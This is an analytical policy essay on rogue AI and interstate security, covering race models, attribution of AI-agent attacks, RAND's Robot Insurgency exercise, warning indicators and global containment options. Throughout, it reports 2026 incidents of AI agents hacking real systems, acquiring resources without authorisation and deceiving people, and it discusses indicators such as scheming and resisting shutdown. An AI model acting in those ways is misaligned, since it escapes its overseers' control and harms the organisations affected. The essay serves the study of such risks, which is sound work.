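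Those percentages come from values Stafford and colleagues chose for the example, so they are not thresholds for real AI. More generally, small safety improvements are harmful only if they lead states to do something they would otherwise have avoided. Once both sides are using the most powerful version anyway, any further improvement makes everyone safer. Very hostile states reach that point sooner because they are willing to accept more danger.

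OpenAI's quick return to hacking tests in July 2026 suggests that at least one leading developer already accepts considerable danger. If so, safer methods would probably help. The model may also not fit such cases well. In the model, disasters follow from a decision to deploy something risky, but in most of the 2026 incidents nobody had decided to release anything.

The other main finding in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the danger depends on the gap between the two states. A state that is far behind, or that wouldn't much mind losing, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind may cut corners on safety, because taking the risk is its best chance to win. In that case, the shared danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may also take more risks, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

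This complicates the American strategy of staying ahead of China. A moderate lead over a capable and hostile rival could be worse than either a tie or a lead so long that the rival gives up. But the race model doesn't measure leads in calendar time, so it can't show whether an American lead of six to eight months counts as moderate or long.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a simplified game are very different from governments and face much lower stakes. But if governments react similarly, *b* depends partly on A's behaviour. A might lower *b* by being visibly careful, or raise it by pulling ahead and frightening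 its rival.

### Could a safe AI defend a country against a rogue one?

A secured state would have powerful AI that does what it's told. The state might use that AI to find intruders, repair software and design vaccines, and so reduce *s*. People who have thought about this disagree sharply about how well it would work.

The optimistic argument is that A, if it is the leader, probably has more processors than a rogue AI and can use them openly. It can run thousands of copies of its best model as guards, while the rogue AI has to steal or rent computing power secretly. A's systems can also read the source code and network plans of the organisations they protect, and fix flaws before outsiders find them. Banks, power companies and the police will cooperate with A's government, while the rogue AI has to deceive them or do without their help. If A keeps its lead, its defences should improve at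 least as quickly as the threat.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that making its own AI safe would be enough to protect a state. His 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most fields. He argues that attack may be easier than defence in some areas. For example, releasing a disease takes far less work than protecting a whole population from it. Careful people also make their AI obey the law and ask permission, and voters may refuse drastic protective measures until after a disaster, whereas an uncontrolled AI would have none of these restraints.

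Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If A's defences stop 99% of attacks, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks gets through. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI makes it easy to try an enormous number of ideas, and that someone looking for a vulnerability needs to find only one.

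But defenders can run the same search on their own software, and each repair is permanent. Stafford and colleagues also cite a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which growing investment in cyber technology by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. The optimists therefore have a better case for computer networks than for biology, because software is quicker to repair than the human body.

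Even a good defence takes time to install. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, note that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that governments dislike paying for protection against threats that may never appear. A's AI might design an excellent defence in a week, but hospitals and water companies might take years to adopt it.

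A also can't count on threats to discourage an attack by a rogue AI. Generous and colleagues warn that such an AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", because its motives would differ from those of human enemies. A would therefore have to stop the attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims that nobody chose. It would have no reason to keep people alive and would be capable enough to achieve its aims. They don't claim to know how it would win, but someone playing a far stronger chess program can also be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. In their view, it would make no difference which country had built the superintelligence or how safe everyone else's weaker AI was.

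These three views imply very different values of *s*. The figures below keep *a* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.20 and are again illustrative. In the last row, *b* is the chance that the rival loses control of a superintelligence specifically.

| View | Assumption it depends on most | *s* | A's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secured leader can defend itself | The leader stays well ahead, and defence can keep up | 0.05 | 2.0% |
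| Attack outruns defence | Harm is easier to cause than to prevent, even for a leader | 0.5 | 10.9% |
| Any uncontrolled superintelligence is fatal | It becomes far more capable than any defender | 1 | 20.8% |

Byrnes and the optimists disagree mainly about the balance between attack and defence, which may differ from one kind of weapon to another. They could therefore agree that A has a long lead and still disagree about the outcome.

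The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is more about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts years, A's guards can improve alongside the threat, and people can learn from smaller failures. If it lasts days, a rival that was months behind could suddenly have a system that outclasses everything A owns, and A would be safe only if it already had a superintelligence under reliable control. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that can be reliably controlled, so they would reject the idea of a secured state at that level of capability.

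The available evidence settles very little of this. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. One generation of models can therefore make a great difference, which suggests that a lead is valuable while it lasts. But nobody was defending the network, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-guarded one would fare. Hacking a network is also far easier than outwitting every government on Earth. The optimists are probably right about agents like those of 2026, which better monitoring could have caught. Their case weakens as attackers become more capable, and no test has yet shown how capable an attacker must be for it to fail.

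Using AI for defence also carries a risk that the optimists tend to overlook. To stop an attack that lasts minutes, A's guards would need permission to act without a person's approval on the networks of its hospitals, banks and power stations. If A lost control of the guards, they would already have access to those networks. If the guards cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 but raised *a* from 0.01 to 0.10, A's risk would be 11.8%, slightly higher than if it had never deployed them. A would do better to let the guards find and repair flaws freely but limit what each can shut down or change without approval.

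### What can a country do at home?

Many useful precautions don't require advanced AI. They are especially important for a country that has none, because it can do very little about *b*. In the earlier example of a country facing two frontier powers, cutting *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 19% to about 4%. But no one has measured how much any real precaution would lower *s*, and a cut that large may not be achievable.

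Jackson makes the most detailed case for this kind of preparation. He sets extinction aside and considers a future in which AI accidents are common and sometimes very damaging. He thinks prevention is still worthwhile but will not be enough.

The obvious first step is to repair known software flaws. Organisations that install repairs once a month would have little time to respond to an AI that can take over a network in hours. Most countries depend on foreign companies to write the repairs, but they can decide how fast their own hospitals and ministries install them. Installing updates quickly is also risky, because a faulty one can disable many machines at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A sensible rule would be to install each update on a few machines first and on the rest within a day or so.

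Organisations can also limit what any AI agent can do to them, whoever owns it. Jackson suggests capping how fast agents can act. For instance, a supplier that caps orders per hour won't ship thousands of parts because a customer's agent made a mistake. He also recommends giving agents narrow permissions, keeping a record of what each one does, and having a way to stop them. Many companies are not ready for this. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

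If an agent gets in anyway, the next task is to isolate whatever it could damage. In many places it isn't clear who has the authority to do that. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson doubts that local officials could as easily disconnect a building they suspect of housing an AI that is disrupting the power grid. Unless they had prepared with the companies involved, they might not be able to work out what to switch off in time.

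Data centres are a particular difficulty because many customers share them. An operator that can't tell which customer's AI is misbehaving may have to choose between leaving that AI running and shutting down every customer's systems, perhaps including a hospital's. Jackson wants operators to invest in ways to find and stop a single system. A country that hosts foreign companies' data centres has a good reason to require this even if it develops no AI itself.

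The last precaution is being able to manage without the system that failed. Jackson warns against redesigning power, water or communications so that they can't work at all without AI. Operators should keep a manual or older way of running them, and emergency services should have another means of communication. This costs money every year and may never look worthwhile. Staff also forget how to use a manual system unless they practise, so a backup they haven't practised using could fail when it's needed.

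Households can do a little as well. Jackson advises people who let an AI agent manage their money to keep some in a separate account that the agent can't reach. Governments could ask people to keep a few days' worth of supplies, as some did during earlier terrorism scares.

Jackson thinks such measures could even help a country that never led in AI to overtake one that did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leading country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 102 to accidents. A follower with the same gains and 5% lower losses would lose only about 97, so it would gain about 3 a year overall while the leader lost 2. The follower would also have avoided much of the cost of developing the technology. This advantage depends on gains and losses being nearly equal, which may never happen.

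None of these measures would stop the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. For smaller failures, Jackson emphasises the practical advantage that most of the measures work even if nobody knows who or what caused the trouble. A hospital can switch to paper records whether a foreign AI is malfunctioning or attacking on orders. But the hospital's government will need to know which it is before deciding how to treat the country the AI came from.

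## Could other governments tell that a rival had lost control?

Other governments probably could not tell quickly unless the developer helped. When a foreign AI agent damages a country's computer systems, its government has to consider four explanations, which can all look the same from inside the victim's network. Another state may have ordered an attack, or criminals may have launched one for money. A developer may have lost track of an agent that it could still switch off, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Or the agent may be a rogue AI that nobody can switch off.

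Computer accidents could look like attacks long before AI agents existed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* cites the Morris worm of 1988, a Cornell graduate student's experiment that went wrong and infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into three separate questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Investigators might prove that an agent ran on a foreign ministry's computers without learning whether the minister, a junior official or an intruder had put it there. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, tracing an operation to government infrastructure is usually not enough to attribute it to that government.

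### What evidence could separate the four explanations?

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim of an AI agent normally sees what the agent does but has no direct way to connect it to an operator. The most useful evidence is the instructions the agent received, because they show whether a person wanted the attack, but outsiders rarely see them.

*Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how a hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed its own records by misconfiguring a file server. From those records, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned that the hacker had sent the agent instructions over the messaging service Telegram. The agent then worked alone, and when one attack failed, it chose a different product to attack. Without the records, investigators might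 have taken that choice as a sign that nobody was controlling the agent.

The table gives some evidence that would support each explanation, and a reason to be careful with it.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| State operation | Orders from officials; targets of military or political value | An agent may have chosen the targets itself |
| Criminals | Ransom demands; instructions to steal money | A state can hire criminals or imitate them |
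| Accident | Records of a test; the developer stops the agent when told about it | Attackers also tell AI models that they are in a test |
| Rogue AI | The agent keeps going despite the developer's real efforts to stop it | A government could pretend that it can't stop an attack |

Telling an AI model that it is in a test or simulation fits both an accident and an attack. In July 2026, attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. The Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Up to eight agents at a time looked for weaknesses, and they stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The operators had told the AI model that the intrusion was an authorised security test. Anthropic had also told Claude that it was in a simulation before Claude accidentally broke into real systems.

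Even with the archive, Dream could not tell which AI model the agents used. The operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, and Dream thought a connection to China was highly probable, but it didn't blame any country or group. Taiwan's government confirmed the intrusion in mid-August without naming a culprit, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026).

Knowing which model was used might not have helped much, since hackers can use a model from another country or one that belongs to somebody else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal agent that ran on hijacked AI models, which kept its operators anonymous.

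The absence of human involvement does not point to a rogue AI either. In November 2026 Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found software flaws and worked out how to exploit them without human help. The hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). They chose to launch the attack but did not steer it.

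A mismatch between skill and purpose may be a better clue. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) were suspicious of a system that applies a state's skill to a trivial aim. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, since few spy agencies would break into 41 servers to learn how a test is scored. But investigators established that aim from OpenAI's records, and a rival government might not share similar records.

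Bollinger and colleagues think investigators could trace an escaped agent to its laboratory early on, but that this would become harder as the agent acquired its own computers.

### Why would nobody believe a denial?

If the evidence pointed to a company in a rival state, that state's government would probably deny having ordered an attack whether or not it had, so the denial would reveal very little.

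Suppose officials in the victim's government think there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect a denial after 95% of deliberate attacks and after every accident. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was deliberate, given a denial, is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

A statement is more convincing if an attacker would be unlikely to make it. Suppose the rival had reported its runaway agent before the victim noticed anything, and officials expect such a warning in 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. The chance that this one was deliberate would then fall from 50% to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why an early warning is much stronger evidence of an accident than a denial after the fact.

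The rival could also hand over the developer's records, but other governments might suspect that it had forged them. Genuine records could reveal how the developer's AI works, so even an innocent government might refuse to share them.

Victims also have to consider that a state could order an attack and then blame it on a runaway agent. The incidents of 2026 have made that excuse more plausible.

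Even an honest admission of lost control can be disputed. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people at OpenAI had decided to switch off safeguards and that the AI had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both could be right, because Cools was talking mainly about responsibility. A hostile government could accept that nobody had ordered an attack and still hold the other state responsible for it.

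### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how American officials might respond to this uncertainty in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

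The sessions had 14, 13, 12 and 11 participants. Of these 50 places, seven went to current or former senior government leaders, 10 to current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one participant in the third session had a government background, while everyone in the fourth did.

Each session began with a briefing about a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

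| Suspected culprit | Advice | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The participants saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

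They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second half of each session was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. All four groups now wanted to attack the agents and to cooperate with other countries, including China. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether civilians should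 destroy machines that might be dangerous.

Participants thought the government lacked, or needed to improve, its ability to:

- shut down selected machines, with help from the companies that make and use them
- analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, find its origin or owner, and establish whether an attack was intended
- deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis
- counterattack a rogue AI
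- communicate over channels that the AI had not compromised
- restore finance, food supply and health care from backup systems
- discuss a rogue AI with China through a back channel set up beforehand

They also wanted a detailed plan written in advance, and thought the United States had not done the work needed to produce one.

An exercise like this can show what information decision-makers would ask for and which of their options conflict. Attribution came up in all four sessions, and the groups were very different, so it was probably not just one group's preoccupation. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, or what real officials would do with lives at stake. Nobody played the Chinese government, so it also can't show whether China would have cooperated. RAND's analysts drew their conclusions from notes of the discussions, not from votes. In their scenario, the truth emerged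 after a week, but a real government might have to act without ever learning it.

Smith and colleagues report no separate advice for an accident at a Chinese company. China would then be both the source of the harm and the country best placed to stop it, so treating it as an enemy could be disastrous.

### A scale of warning levels

In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a way for governments to notice signs of trouble before a crisis. It is based on a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. It separates indicators, which are kinds of behaviour to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour.

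The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing an aim while appearing to comply
- deception, or giving people false beliefs
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users
- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, including access to other computers
- goal misgeneralisation, or pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong in new situations
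- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found documented cases of all seven. In one case, researchers trained an AI system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the right.

The documented cases determine the warning level.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
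| 0, Baseline | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, High | Incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
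| 5, Emergency | Control has broken down, correction doesn't work, and the harm is large |

The most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. Ritika Verma, one of the method's designers, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

The designers did not give a current level in February. On 6 August IST placed that summer's incidents involving Hugging Face, Anthropic and Britain's AISI at Level 2. Its reasons were that agents had affected real systems outside the tests and that all the incidents involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

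The Level 2 rating looks low by the scale's own wording. In the AISI case, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code accepted, and IST identified three indicators: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Two indicators together are a sign of Level 3, and three in one case are a sign of Level 4. Level 4 seems too high, because a person refused the code and AISI found no evidence of harm. But Level 3 would have been at least as defensible as Level 2, and the case for it grew stronger when OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The scale is unclear about how many of a level's conditions have to be met, so two rival governments could easily rate the same event differently.

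The method also depends on people reporting what they find. Hugging Face, AISI and the developers all published accounts of the summer's incidents. A government watching a secretive foreign laboratory would have few documented cases to count, so it might underestimate the danger.

### Looking for signs in public sources

In a paper published in June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, Bollinger and colleagues studied whether outsiders could detect loss of control without a developer's cooperation. Over 12 weeks they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and investigation from public sources. They considered both an agent that escapes and gathers resources and an agent that gradually exceeds its operators' intentions after an institution installs it.

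They identified 12 kinds of observable trace and prioritised three. One is worrying behaviour by AI systems in conversations that users publish. Another is unexpected connections to outside computers, including traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. The third is any difference between what a system reports to its operators and what it does.

Detection from public sources seems partly feasible. The best evidence comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which collected more than 183,000 published transcripts of conversations with AI. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. These figures don't show how common such behaviour is, because people are more likely to publish strange conversations than ordinary ones. The rise could also partly reflect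 wider use of AI agents.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public sources alone can't reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they had no confirmed case to test their methods on. They say outsiders can monitor all three priority signs without help from laboratories or intelligence agencies, but they rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copies as low unless regulators give access to data. This is a serious weakness for a foreign government, because unexpected connections and copies would be among the most useful signs of an escaped agent.

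The Medicare breach would probably have gone unnoticed. It happened during an internal test, so no customer could have published a transcript. The attack on Hugging Face left more public traces because the agents passed information through file-sharing websites, but anyone who found those traces would still have had to work out whose agents had left them.

Public sources will also reveal less about a secretive country. Several of the 12 traces come from procurement records, regulatory filings and incident databases, which are available only if governments and companies publish them. Leaks help a little. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally exposed details of Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store, weeks before announcing the model.

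### Why might the rival learn late, or hide what happened?

A rival government that is asked for an explanation may not have one, because the developer hasn't noticed anything wrong. IST found that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the 2026 cases it studied, and OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to discover some of the cases.

Gradual failures are harder still to recognise. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that installs an AI system to manage military supplies. The system starts to reroute them according to its own assessment of threats and gives convincing reasons when questioned. Six months later, in a real conflict, the ministry discovers that troops at the front don't have what they need. Until then, it would have sincerely told any foreign government that its AI was under control. A neighbour that saw the supplies moving might have thought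 the country was preparing for war.

Once officials know they have lost control, they have reasons to keep quiet. An admission could lead to demands for compensation or foreign inspection, and might reveal what the country's AI can do. Rivals would also learn that the country was distracted. Participants in RAND's exercise worried that other states would take advantage of an American crisis, and officials in Beijing would presumably have the same worry in a Chinese one.

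The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the radiation. The wind direction and the mix of radioactive material indicated that it came from a Soviet reactor. An AI agent running on rented or hijacked computers in several countries might leave no such evidence of its origin, so a government could hope to hide a loss of control for much longer.

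### How could an accident lead to retaliation?

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. The timing led some officials to suspect Iraq, but the culprits turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The United States did not retaliate.

How sure officials need to be before retaliating depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the attack was deliberate, *B* the benefit of retaliating against a real attacker, and *H* the harm of striking a state that had not attacked. Retaliation looks worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, so *p* must be above *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be four times the benefit, officials need to be more than 80% sure.

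If they expect another attack and think retaliation would prevent it, *B* rises. Once *B* equals *C*, anything over 50% is enough. This could explain why RAND's participants became more aggressive when they thought about further attacks, even though they still didn't know who was responsible.

The rival's government would know that it had not ordered anything, so it would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and might respond in kind. Retaliation could also make the original problem worse by disabling the developer's networks, which might cut off the engineers trying to stop the agent.

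Governments have often been more patient than this. The United States and Britain took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and the American response included sanctions but not force. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that such agents will intensify competition between states by making attacks cheaper, but it also mentions that states want to avoid undue escalation. An accident misread as an attack is therefore most dangerous if it kills people while the two countries are already in a crisis, when waiting eight months would seem impossible.

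### Would more spying on laboratories help?

Better intelligence on a rival's laboratories could prevent some of these mistakes. A government that knew which agents a laboratory was running, and whether its engineers were struggling to stop one, might tell an accident from an attack within hours. It could also alert the rival's government if the laboratory had not reported the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tolerate this kind of observation in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they promised not to interfere with each other's technical means of checking compliance, such as satellites.

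A spy who has broken into a laboratory's network to read its records may also be able to alter or delete them, whereas a satellite can't damage the missile silo it photographs. If the laboratory discovers the intrusion, it can't reliably tell whether the spy wanted information or was preparing sabotage. The suspicion would be reasonable, because saboteurs need to study their target first. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, needed detailed knowledge of the plant's control systems. Spying would look even more threatening if states had adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and openly threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects.

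Laboratory staff might also mistake a foreign intruder for one of their own AI agents, or the reverse. If they mistook their own agent for an intruder, an accident could start a dispute even if it never affected another country.

The objection applies mainly to breaking into a laboratory's systems. A government can study a rival's published models, satellite images and public records with much less risk. It will learn less this way about internal tests, where most of the known incidents of 2026 began. It can also keep detailed records of what AI agents do on its own networks, and no rival could mistake that for sabotage. Hugging Face and OpenAI confirmed the source of the July attack by comparing their records, without having to spy on each other.

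## What could other states do once control had been lost?

Other states could do a lot to protect themselves, but they could rarely end the crisis. While the system runs only in the country that built it, that country's government controls the buildings, power supply and staff. Once copies are running in many countries, each government can deal with those on its own territory but has no reliable way to remove the rest.

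### One country or many

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an uncontrolled AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. People can contain the AI by denying it enough of these. The best time to do so is the short period when a capable AI has broken free but still depends on computers that people can identify. The table compares what outsiders could do during that period with what they could do later.

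| Option | System still in the rival's territory | System spread across many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Offer help | Could be decisive, but the rival can refuse | Useful in every country that accepts it |
| Isolate networks | Blocks some routes out of the country | Requires cutting infected networks at home too |
| Cut cloud services and chip supply | Stops the system renting computers abroad; chips already installed keep working | Cloud companies can close its accounts; chip controls act too slowly |
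| Strike facilities | Might destroy the system, but could start a war | Destroys some copies and leaves the others |
| Defend at home | Always possible | Becomes the main task |

Only the offer of help needs the rival's consent. The other measures leave the system running, except for a strike, which uses force against a state that may be a victim of the same accident. Unlike the sabotage proposed under MAIM, a strike at this stage would also come after the system has had a chance to escape. Nobody knows how a nuclear-armed rival would respond. Generous and colleagues point out that states have not made their red lines on AI clear, and ask whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

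After the system has spread, the country where it started matters less. Gruetzemacher notes that a government that wants to remove copies from foreign computers must either get those countries' cooperation or violate their sovereignty.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre. The next restricts networks or whole groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down power and factories, which could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Governments may have little chance to move gradually from the first class to the second, because he expects that a system that has spread beyond one data centre will probably be in more than two or three.

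The right response also depends on whether the system is resisting. If several AI systems have triggered one another, as trading programs can in a market crash, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset. If a system opposes its operators, he wants officials to authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the danger is over. It may be hard to tell from abroad which kind of failure the rival has.

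A system that has been contained could still have dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and resume operating when the restrictions end. If the rival reopened its networks too early, other countries could face the same danger again, so they have an interest in how the rival cleans up as well as in how it handles the emergency.

### What could the United States do alone?

In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer examined three measures the United States might take alone at short notice. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread worldwide, or soon would, and that it threatened the survival of the American government and human welfare.

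The most destructive measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes in space can send damaging voltages through electronics on the ground. By Vermeer's rough estimate, one warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

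Nobody can be sure how much equipment the pulse would destroy. Walls weaken it, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces its strength tenfold. Large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so a pulse might cut off the AI's power, but hospitals and the people fighting the AI would lose power too. The pulse would also look like a nuclear first strike, and other nuclear powers might fire back. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If authorities know which data centres the AI is using, cutting the power to those centres would probably be better.

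The second measure is to shut down the global internet, so that copies of the AI can't spread further or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Stop networks from directing traffic to one another.** The US government would need control of nearly all the largest carriers at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- **Disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its central servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this looks more practical. However, stored copies of the directory would keep most of the internet working for about a day.
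- **Disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet.** There are more than 1,000 of these buildings and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection would be physically impossible in the time available.

Disabling the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, is the easiest way to shut the internet down but might also be the least useful. People depend on the directory because they can't remember numerical addresses, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Any successful shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services, industrial controls and the armed forces. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

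Vermeer's third measure is to release two kinds of specialised AI tools. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue AI and delete it. In principle, either could reach any computer the rogue AI had reached, and would do less damage to bystanders than a pulse or an internet shutdown.

Both kinds would have to be very good at hacking. Vermeer thought it reasonable to assume that AI could do this by the time a dangerous rogue AI existed, and the results of AISI's Zero Energy test a year later support him. Control is harder, because a hunter with strict limits might lose to an opponent that has none, but a hunter without limits could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal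 what it used.

Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two measures, but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them only to remove a system that people had already contained, because they don't immediately cut off the infrastructure it depends on. They also create a diplomatic problem, because if an American hunter AI entered Chinese data centres without permission, Beijing would face a cyberattack on top of the original emergency.

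Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention and plans made with other countries beforehand are essential. His assessment covers global action by one country and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a building. Local measures may work much better, but a state can't use them in a rival's data centres without the rival's cooperation.

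### Who can a threat influence?

A government would normally try to change a rival's behaviour by threatening it. Generous and colleagues explain that threats work only on an opponent that can recognise them, weigh the consequences and change course to avoid punishment. A rogue AI might understand a threat and still have no reason to care about sanctions or prosecution. Even bombing might have little effect on a system that has copies elsewhere and its own supply of electricity and computing power.

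Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about discouraging an AI by making success unlikely. If power stations and networks are hard to take over, a system considering a takeover is more likely to fail, so it may not try. This requires the system to plan ahead and prefer to wait, but not to fear punishment. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Public discussion of these defences may also help the AI. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI models on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an enemy one's war plans. A secret defence cannot deter an AI, however, so governments would have to show that they were prepared without revealing exactly how.

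The rival's government can still respond to threats, but threatening to punish it unless it stops the system is a poor approach. If the government's best effort had only a 20% chance of success, it would still face an 80% chance of punishment after making that effort. It would therefore have a fairly weak reason to try and a strong reason to hide the failure. Demanding something it can certainly do, such as cutting the power to a building or handing over records, would work better.

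Other states also need to leave the government able to act. If sanctions disable its networks, or a strike kills the engineers who understand the AI system, nobody may be left who can shut the system down.

### How well have governments prepared?

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues looked at three stages of an emergency: detecting a loss of control, escalating the response and containing the system. They found serious gaps in all three.

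At the detection stage, experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and people can alter open-weight models with little or no oversight. At the escalation stage, developers had no consistent approach, and there were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. At the containment stage, firewalls and malware detection were essential but might not be enough.

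The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It recommends that governments share more information, including about computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers. It also recommends that developers write clear procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Most of these steps would help a country deal with its own AI, but would help much less with a foreign system unless the foreign government took them too. The study's recommendation to improve international coordination may therefore matter most to other countries.

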